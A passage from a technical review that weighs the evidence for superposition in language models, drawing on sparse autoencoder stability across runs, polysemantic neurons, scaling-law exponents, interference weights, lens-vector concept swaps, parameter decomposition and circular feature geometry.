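Makelov and colleagues used a stricter test on a narrow task. GPT-2 Small can complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary", and earlier research had identified the parts of the network that do this. The activations there must carry the two names and their order, so the researchers knew what information a good dictionary should let them change.

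They first built a reference dictionary from labels. Its atom for "the recipient is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts in which that is true, minus the overall average. Replacing one such atom with another changed the model's answer as intended in more than 80% of cases. They then tried the same edits with SAEs, allowing up to two, four or six atoms to change.

SAEs trained on prompts from this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient. SAEs with fixed random atoms, trained on the same data, did much worse, so the learned directions clearly mattered here. Limiting the number of atoms makes the test demanding, because enough random directions can produce almost any change.

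SAEs trained on general text, the source of most published dictionaries, did no better than SAEs with random atoms. Edits using the general-text SAEs often had to change 32 or more atoms to have a noticeable effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the SAEs with random atoms were trained on the task itself. Still, learned directions succeeded most clearly in a setting where researchers had chosen the task and restricted the data to it.

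### Do separate runs find the same atoms?

If the activations have one true set of features and SAEs find it, two SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should agree. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that only 30% of the atoms were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 atoms for one layer of Llama 3 8B. SAEs with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs. By contrast, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports 94% agreement between two GPT-2 dictionaries of 3,072 atoms. Agreement evidently depends on the size and type of the dictionary, and probably on the model too.

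In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 atoms, on one layer of GPT-2 and compared individual atoms across runs. They counted an atom as found again if another run had an atom whose cosine with it was at least 0.7. On average, an atom was found again in about 75% of the other runs. Chance cannot explain this, because in 768 dimensions, the width of GPT-2 Small, the probability that any of 16,384 uniformly random directions comes that close to a given atom is below $10^{-77}$.

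Many atoms reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, a difference that the average obscures. Removing the stable atoms damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable atoms were active on fewer tokens (0.18%, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones), and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words.

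However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable atoms of one run lie mostly in the same lower-dimensional part of the activation space as those of another, so they are not simply noise. Suppose the activations contain a feature that varies around a circle, such as the day of the week. One run might learn atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. The closest pairs have a cosine of 0.5, so none of the atoms match, but both sets span the same plane.

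A match also does not always identify a feature. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, could predict from a single run which TopK atoms would reappear, and the best single predictor was how many close neighbours an atom had. Part of this may be mechanical, because if every run puts many atoms in the same region, any atom there will probably have a counterpart within the threshold, even if the individual atoms land in different places each time.

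Agreement between runs can also come from the training procedure. Archetypal SAEs, which tie their atoms to examples from the data, seemed unusually stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes this stability to the runs' shared starting point, and Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which the advantage disappeared once each run had its own starting point.

Image dictionaries look far more stable, but they are usually compared only by the kind of atom they contain. ICA and many versions of sparse coding all learn oriented edges. No one seems to have reported how many individual image atoms recur from one run to the next, and there is good reason to expect a low number. Photographs have much the same statistics after a small shift, so a shifted dictionary should fit about as well. For stripes that repeat every four pixels, moving the atom by half a pixel already lowers its cosine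 similarity with the original to about 0.7. Two good dictionaries of edges could therefore fail the test that Gerasimov and colleagues apply to SAEs.

The image literature has a simple description of what its atoms share. Bergstra and colleagues, for example, treat them as shifted and rotated versions of a single edge. For activations, we have no comparable list of transformations that would show two different atoms to be versions of the same thing. The shared subspaces are the closest equivalent so far. Until a better description exists, agreement between runs is stronger evidence that activations have reproducible structure than that each atom is a feature.

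### What a failed control leaves open

Interpretable atoms are evidence for superposition only if they are more likely to turn up with it than without it. Suppose they would turn up 90% of the time if a layer held more features than dimensions. Finding them is then strong evidence for superposition if they would turn up only 10% of the time otherwise, but no evidence if they would turn up 90% of the time either way. The controls on random networks and random atoms raise the estimate of how often interpretable atoms would turn up without superposition. This weakens the evidence from finding them, but does not make superposition less likely than it was before anyone trained a dictionary.

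Superposition is a claim about the network, while these tests concern the SAE and its scores. An SAE can miss features that are in superposition, as the experiments with planted features showed. It can also go wrong without any superposition, as in the earlier example of feature absorption, where the two directions were perpendicular. Neither failure shows how many features the network has. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not as a verdict on SAEs.

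The same reasoning applies to the heavy-tailed responses that random atoms give to photographs. Image atoms are easier to check, though, because people can look at the photograph and confirm that there is an edge where the atom is active, whatever produced the edge. For an atom in a language model, the usual check is another description of the text.

Some researchers respond that dictionaries do not need to recover true features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the atoms of an SAE are best viewed as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses. Engineers often treat decompositions this way. JPEG compression, for example, works well by writing parts of a photograph as sums of cosine patterns, even though the objects in the photograph are not made of these patterns.

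There is some evidence for this kind of usefulness. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise professions from texts where gender always predicted the profession. In the smaller of two models, a person read descriptions of 67 relevant atoms and switched off the 55 that seemed unrelated to profession. Accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off the same number of random atoms had no effect.

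Claims that dictionaries are useful also need to be tested against simpler methods. At detecting a concept that someone has already named, classifiers built on SAE atoms do worse on average than logistic regression on the activations, even when labels are few or unreliable. Dictionaries may be more valuable for suggesting concepts that nobody thought to look for, but that value is harder to measure.

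The pragmatic defence also weakens the argument about superposition. If a dictionary can be useful when its model of the data is false, its usefulness is weak evidence that the model is true.

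## Measurements and interventions inside trained networks

Researchers choose how many atoms a dictionary has, so we cannot infer from its size how many features a layer holds. We need evidence from the network's own neurons, weights and responses to intervention, which can show that feature directions overlap, that features outnumber dimensions, or that the network uses the features.

Overlap between features doesn't show that they outnumber a layer's dimensions. Features that outnumber dimensions must overlap, but two features 60 degrees apart in a layer of width 1,000 also overlap, even if the other 998 dimensions are empty. Similarly, researchers can often read a property from a layer's activations even when no later layer uses that property.

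### Other reasons for polysemantic neurons

If 10,000 features each activate at least one of a layer's 1,000 neurons, the average neuron responds to at least ten of them. Superposition therefore produces polysemantic neurons, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues point out in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023). The inference from polysemantic neurons to superposition is much weaker, because neurons can become polysemantic even in layers with more than enough neurons for their features.

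Rotation is the simplest case. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) note in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* that neurons are polysemantic even with perpendicular features if those features do not line up with the neurons, as in the earlier example of a code rotated by 45 degrees. This explanation works well for the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, because nothing makes features line up with its axes.

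Checking whether features are perpendicular works less well as a test for superposition just after a ReLU, where no activation is negative. Two vectors without negative entries are perpendicular only if no neuron is active in both, so two features that activate the same neuron can't have perpendicular activation patterns. This overlap doesn't show whether features outnumber neurons.

A network may also spread a feature over several neurons for reliability. Suppose a feature can change each neuron's output by at most 1, and each neuron has independent noise of typical size 0.2. Over four neurons, one feature could use the pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) and another (1, 1, −1, −1). Averaging the four outputs, with signs matched to a feature's pattern, recovers that feature with noise of 0.1. All four neurons are polysemantic because they respond to both features, but the two directions are perpendicular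 and two of the four dimensions are unused.

The same effect can arise by chance, which researchers call incidental polysemanticity. Suppose a layer of 1,000 neurons represents 100 features, and random starting weights determine which neuron represents each feature. Each of the 4,950 pairs of features has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so about five pairs are expected to share one, even though about 900 neurons represent no feature at all. If this sharing barely hurts the network's performance, training may never separate the features.

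Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that process each position separately) form as sparse a feature basis as SAEs do. A layer has exactly as many neurons as dimensions, so a sparse description of what a network computes does not by itself require an overcomplete dictionary.

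### Three neurons for one compound word

Better evidence comes from looking at how several polysemantic neurons work together. Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes, which are classifiers limited to a few neurons, on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained one set of probes to detect 21 two-token compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their parts.

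In the first test, many single neurons distinguished the compound word almost perfectly, responding to it but not to either of its words in other pairs. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model was active for both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were fragments of German words that begin with "Schönhe", so looking only at those 20 would miss nearly everything else it responds to.

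For "social security", Gurnee and colleagues found three such neurons in one layer. Each responded more strongly to some other inputs than to "social security", but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

A rough calculation shows why this code is efficient. If each neuron responds to a random 1% of phrases, only one phrase in a million activates all three neurons in a given set. A layer of 1,000 neurons contains about 166 million sets of three, so a very large number of phrases can each have their own set. Two-token phrases are also unusually easy to store this way because only one can end at any given position, so two of them never interfere by being active together.

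This is good evidence that features share neurons, and so that their directions overlap. It does not show that a layer represents more features than it has neurons, because Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound words in layers with far more neurons than that. They argue that a network would need superposition to represent the huge number of possible phrases. The evidence also does not show that the network uses the combined signal, since the researchers added up the three activations. They acknowledge that probing offers limited insight into causes.

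They also warn that a feature may need several neurons even without superposition. A network could represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for being alive, one for being female and one for playing soccer. A probe would need all three, even though each neuron has a single clear meaning. This kind of combination seems a poor explanation for "social security", since those neurons respond to so many unrelated phrases, but a probe's accuracy alone cannot rule it out.

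The weights provide less direct evidence. In an idealised model of how neurons could detect phrases in superposition, neurons have large input weights and large negative biases, so each neuron is active only when several inputs are active together. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mostly in the first quarter of the layers.

In middle layers, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seem to have one meaning each, such as "this text is in French". Setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French text by 8% in the smallest model and left other languages nearly unaffected. In the largest model, which has about 40 times as many neurons, the loss rose by only 0.2%. This is evidence that the models use these features, but it covers only features that have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues also could not rule out that these neurons respond to something else that is very rare.

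All seven models belong to the Pythia family and use every neuron on every token. Many newer language models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. In small artificial tests by Chaudhari and colleagues, such models stored fewer features per dimension as the number of experts grew, so the Pythia results may not apply to mixtures of experts.

### Does superposition explain why wider models do better?

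In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) looked instead for evidence in how the loss of language models falls as the models grow. The loss falls smoothly, roughly as a power of model size. They argue that interference accounts for much of this, and they derive how fast the loss should fall.

Take $n$ features stored along unit directions in a layer of width $m$, and suppose only feature $j$ is active, with value $v$. A linear readout of any other feature $i$ should give zero but gives $v\,(w_i \cdot w_j)$. The total squared error over the other features is

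$$v^2 \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 .$$

For random directions, the average of $(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$ is exactly $1/m$. If $w_j$ is the first coordinate axis, the inner product is the first coordinate of $w_i$. The squares of the $m$ coordinates of $w_i$ add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average. The error is therefore about $v^2(n-1)/m$, so doubling the width halves it.

Arranging the directions more carefully can reduce their average squared overlap only slightly. By the Welch bound, this average is also at least $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$. For 50,000 directions in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 0.000224, compared with 0.000244 for random directions.

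A network without superposition would instead store the $m$ most frequent features and ignore the others, so its loss would depend on how often the ignored features occur. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $1/i$, which is roughly true of tokens, the loss is proportional to $\ln(n/m)$. With 50,000 features, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would lower this loss by only 18%, rather than 50%.

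Liu and colleagues confirmed both patterns in small networks with planted features. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing a training term that shrinks or grows the weights. With strong superposition, the loss fell roughly as $1/m$ for several distributions of feature frequency, and faster only when the frequencies dropped off very steeply.

They then examined four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and used the token's row in the output head, the matrix that turns the last activation vector into a score for every token, as its direction. The average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. After they subtracted a constant for the part of the loss that does not depend on model size, the remaining loss fell as $m^{-0.91 \pm 0.04}$. The published scaling law for the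 Chinchilla models implies an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

These exponents are much closer to the prediction for strong superposition than to the alternative, in which a layer drops the rarer tokens. But treating tokens as features means that the vocabulary size, which engineers choose before training, sets the number of features. An output head with 50,000 rows of length 4,096 has overlapping rows however it is trained, and rows left at their random starting values would show the same $1/m$ overlap. The architecture therefore guarantees that the measurement will show overlapping directions and more features than dimensions.

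The output head is also a special case because it only has to rank tokens. If a thousand tokens have unit directions spaced evenly around a circle, a two-dimensional vector can give any one of them the highest score. Storing a thousand features in a hidden layer for later computation is harder because later layers must recover the values of many features. Liu and colleagues did not measure features in the hidden layers.

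The exponent has other possible explanations. Earlier theories attribute a loss proportional to $1/m$ to the averaging of noise over more parameters, although Liu and colleagues consider those theories better suited to models with more parameters than they need. Wider models are also usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the loss due to limited depth may shrink at a similar rate. They do not know the form of that loss, so it is not yet known how much of the measured trend comes from interference.

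### A connection that makes predictions worse

If directions overlap because a layer has too few dimensions to keep them separate, some of the network's connections should be harmful by-products. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found one such connection in a single-layer transformer with a width of 256 and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens.

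Part of the model's prediction comes directly from the current token. Multiplying the input and output matrices gives a table of how much each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. The table has about 16.8 million entries, but the two matrices contain only 2.1 million numbers, so training cannot set each entry separately.

For the token "IN", the largest entry favours "utions" as the next token, a combination that never occurs in the training text. Whenever this entry affects a prediction, it raises the loss. Turner and colleagues attribute the entry to superposition, because nothing in training would make an entry this large if it could be set independently of the others.

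Its influence is only about a thousandth of that of the most influential entries for "IN", because other parts of the network usually outweigh it. Its influence might have shrunk further with longer training, since the loss was still falling when training stopped. Even so, this is unusually direct evidence of interference in a trained language model, because it rests on a measured effect on the loss. As in the study of scaling, the network was designed to have more tokens than dimensions.

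Turner and colleagues also expanded the whole model into 331 million such connections between tokens, positions, learned features and outputs. Removing the 70% with the least influence raised the loss by only about 0.01, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. But nearly half of a random sample of connections were helpful on average. This choice of features did not reveal a short list of true connections, if the model has one.

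Shi and colleagues also list vulnerability to small, deliberately chosen input changes, seen earlier in the toy models, among the phenomena that superposition might explain. But this vulnerability can occur without overlapping features. In a single linear readout of 10,000 pixels with weights of 0.01 or −0.01, changing every pixel by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by 1, whereas changing every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes the output by 0.01.

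### Swapping one concept for another

Replacing one direction with another can show whether the network uses the original, which observation alone cannot do. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) describes such experiments on Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers first computed a direction, which they call a lens vector, for every token in the vocabulary. They measured how a small change in the residual stream at a given layer affects the final layer, at the current position and at later ones, and averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts. A token's lens vector is the direction that, on average, most raises that token's score. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors were active beyond what random directions would produce.

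In one experiment, researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", the lens vector for that word was strongly active. When the researchers replaced it with the "Rugby" vector and left everything perpendicular to the two vectors unchanged, the model answered "Rugby".

Lens vectors are derived from effects on the output, so their construction partly guarantees this success. For a fairer test, the researchers obtained a vector for each concept without the lens, by taking the activations after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a sparse component, made of up to 16 lens vectors with positive coefficients, and a remainder. The sparse component contained only 6 to 7% of the variance.

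Another experiment used questions that depend on an unstated intermediate concept, such as "spider" in "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" The vectors came from prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways, and the sparse component contained 10 to 15% of the variance. The table shows how often each swap worked. In the naming task, a swap succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most probable outputs. In the question task, the answer that fits the new intermediate concept had to be the most probable output.

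| Part that the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Unspoken intermediate step |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| Sparse component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The sparse component produced most of the effect in both tasks, although it was a small part of the vector. In the naming task, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, so the difference does not come from larger changes. The last row suggests that even the remainder worked mainly by causing later layers to activate the lens vectors again.

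The second task is more convincing because the swapped concept is not itself the answer. Exchanging "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The same replacement of "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 such swaps produced the intended answer, and 101 did when the researchers doubled the swaps' strength. Most failures occurred where the original concept had been only weakly active.

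Of the three findings, this one is strong evidence that the model uses the lens vectors. It does not show how many features the model has, because the method defines one vector per token. Any model whose vocabulary is larger than its width will have more lens vectors than dimensions, even if it has few features.

Suppose a model had only 20 features, such as "animal", "has eight legs" and "makes webs", each with a direction perpendicular to the others. The lens vector for "spider" would be a mixture of several features, and the vector for "ant" would be a different mixture. Swapping the two vectors would still change the number of legs the model reports. Thousands of words could have useful lens vectors in this model, all within 20 dimensions and without superposition. *Verbalizable Representations* interprets the lens vectors as part of a larger overcomplete set of features, but it takes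 this interpretation from the superposition hypothesis and does not test it.

### Taking the weights apart

Weights offer another way to count. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split the weight matrices of a small language model, with four layers and 67 million parameters, into simple pieces. They write each matrix as

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top},$$

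so that each piece reads the input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes its output along another, $u_c$. A matrix may have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which leaves room for features in superposition.

Any matrix can be split into pieces in endless ways, so the number of pieces would be meaningless without further conditions. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore look for pieces of which only a few are necessary for any given input. Removing the unnecessary ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, must not change the network's output. During training, an adversarial procedure searches for the removals that change the output most.

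The earlier layer with three features in two dimensions shows why this condition matters. Suppose the next layer multiplies $h$ by the matrix with rows $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$, then applies a ReLU. Each row is one piece of the matrix. If only the first feature is active, the second and third pieces contribute negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero, so removing those pieces does not change the output. Although the matrix has rank two, it has three pieces, and each can be removed separately when its feature is inactive.

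If a layer simply copies two perpendicular features, its matrix can also be written as a sum of three pieces of the form $\tfrac{2}{3} w_i w_i^{\top}$. For the input (1, 0), the pieces contribute about (0.67, 0), (0.17, −0.29) and (0.17, 0.29), which add up to the correct output, (1, 0). Removing any of them changes the output, so this split fails the test, while a split into two pieces passes it.

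If a single matrix had more such pieces than its rank, and the network needed each of them on some inputs, that would be evidence for all three findings. The comparison has to be made separately for each matrix, because a model with many matrices can have a total far larger than the width of any layer.

It would also help if the number of pieces stopped growing when researchers allowed more of them. A larger SAE usually finds more atoms, often by splitting old ones, so its count depends on the method. Bushnaq and colleagues report less of this splitting than in transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate what a layer computes. Their result is encouraging for counting pieces, though that was not their main aim.

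The pieces matter to the model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues used them to manually rewrite a part of the network involved in predicting words about emotions, and the change had the intended effect. They add that calling the pieces the network's true mechanisms requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

### Circles that one can read in two ways

Any count of features also depends on what is treated as one feature. Language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. Engels and colleagues interpret each circle as a single two-dimensional feature whose angle gives the day or month.

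On this interpretation, counting a dictionary's atoms can overstate the number of features. The layer has a single feature for the day of the week, which uses exactly the two dimensions it needs, but the dictionary might learn one atom for each day. Those seven atoms in a plane would look like strong superposition.

Prieto and colleagues offer another explanation. They obtain similar circles from correlated one-dimensional features. To see how this can happen, suppose each of the four seasons is a separate feature with variance 1. Neighbouring seasons have a correlation of 0.4, because texts often mention them together, and opposite seasons have a correlation of 0.1.

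The variance of these features then divides into four patterns:

| Pattern | Variance |
|---|---|
| All four seasons together | 1.9 |
| Spring against autumn | 0.9 |
| Summer against winter | 0.9 |
| Spring and autumn against summer and winter | 0.3 |

A linear network with room for three dimensions minimizes its loss by dropping the last pattern. In the plane of the two middle patterns, spring lies at 0 degrees, summer at 90, autumn at 180 and winter at 270. The seasons form a circle in calendar order, although no one built a circular feature into the setup. The network also represents four features in three dimensions, so this circle does involve superposition.

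If Engels and colleagues are right about a circle, its features are not single directions, and it provides no evidence that features outnumber dimensions. If Prieto and colleagues are right, the features are single directions and can outnumber the dimensions, but they are not independent, and interference between them can be useful. For example, when the twelve months are evenly spaced around the circle, the directions for June and July have a cosine of 0.87, so a mention of June also raises the readout for July, which is a reasonable guess in a text about summer.

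Neither explanation fits the usual picture, in which sparse features are independent and interference is pure noise. One could try to distinguish the two explanations using texts in which opposite months, such as January and July, both matter. If the months have separate features, both could be active and their contributions to the plane would cancel, whereas a single angle can take only one value at a time.

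Models also use shapes other than circles. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in a few dimensions. Families of sparse features divide this curve into short stretches, with each feature responding to its own stretch, much as some cells in an animal's brain respond to particular places. The number of sparse features therefore depends on how finely they divide the curve, even though the model tracks only one quantity.

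In the lens experiments, number words did not appear among the active lens vectors while the model was breaking lines, and swapping the number vectors did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, number words did appear, and the same kind of swap changed the answer. A list of features based on vocabulary would therefore miss the representation the model uses to break lines.

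Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that sparse coding can still help find features with this richer geometry. But researchers have to decide which atoms belong to the same feature before counting features.

### What a test of the count would need

Researchers can intervene on a network but not on the scene behind an old photograph, so networks allow stronger tests of what an atom stands for. So far, researchers have mostly used interventions to show that particular directions matter. To test the superposition hypothesis, they would have to take more candidate features than the layer has dimensions and show that each has its own effect on later layers. A few successful swaps cannot show this, since they would also succeed in the model with only 20 features.

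Testing each direction separately would not be enough either. Suppose a plane encodes a single angle, and each of the next layer's 100 neurons responds to a different narrow range of angles. Separate tests could then find 100 directions with distinct effects, all from one two-dimensional feature. Activating two candidate directions together can distinguish this case from separate features. In the layer with three features, adding $w_1$ and $w_2$ activates both readouts at half strength, whereas adding two directions in the angle example produces an intermediate angle, which activates a different neuron.

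In a layer of width 256, like the one that Turner and colleagues studied, 300 candidates would already exceed the width, and they would form 44,850 pairs. A computer could test all these pairs on many inputs. Finding 300 candidates that are not mixtures of one another would be harder.
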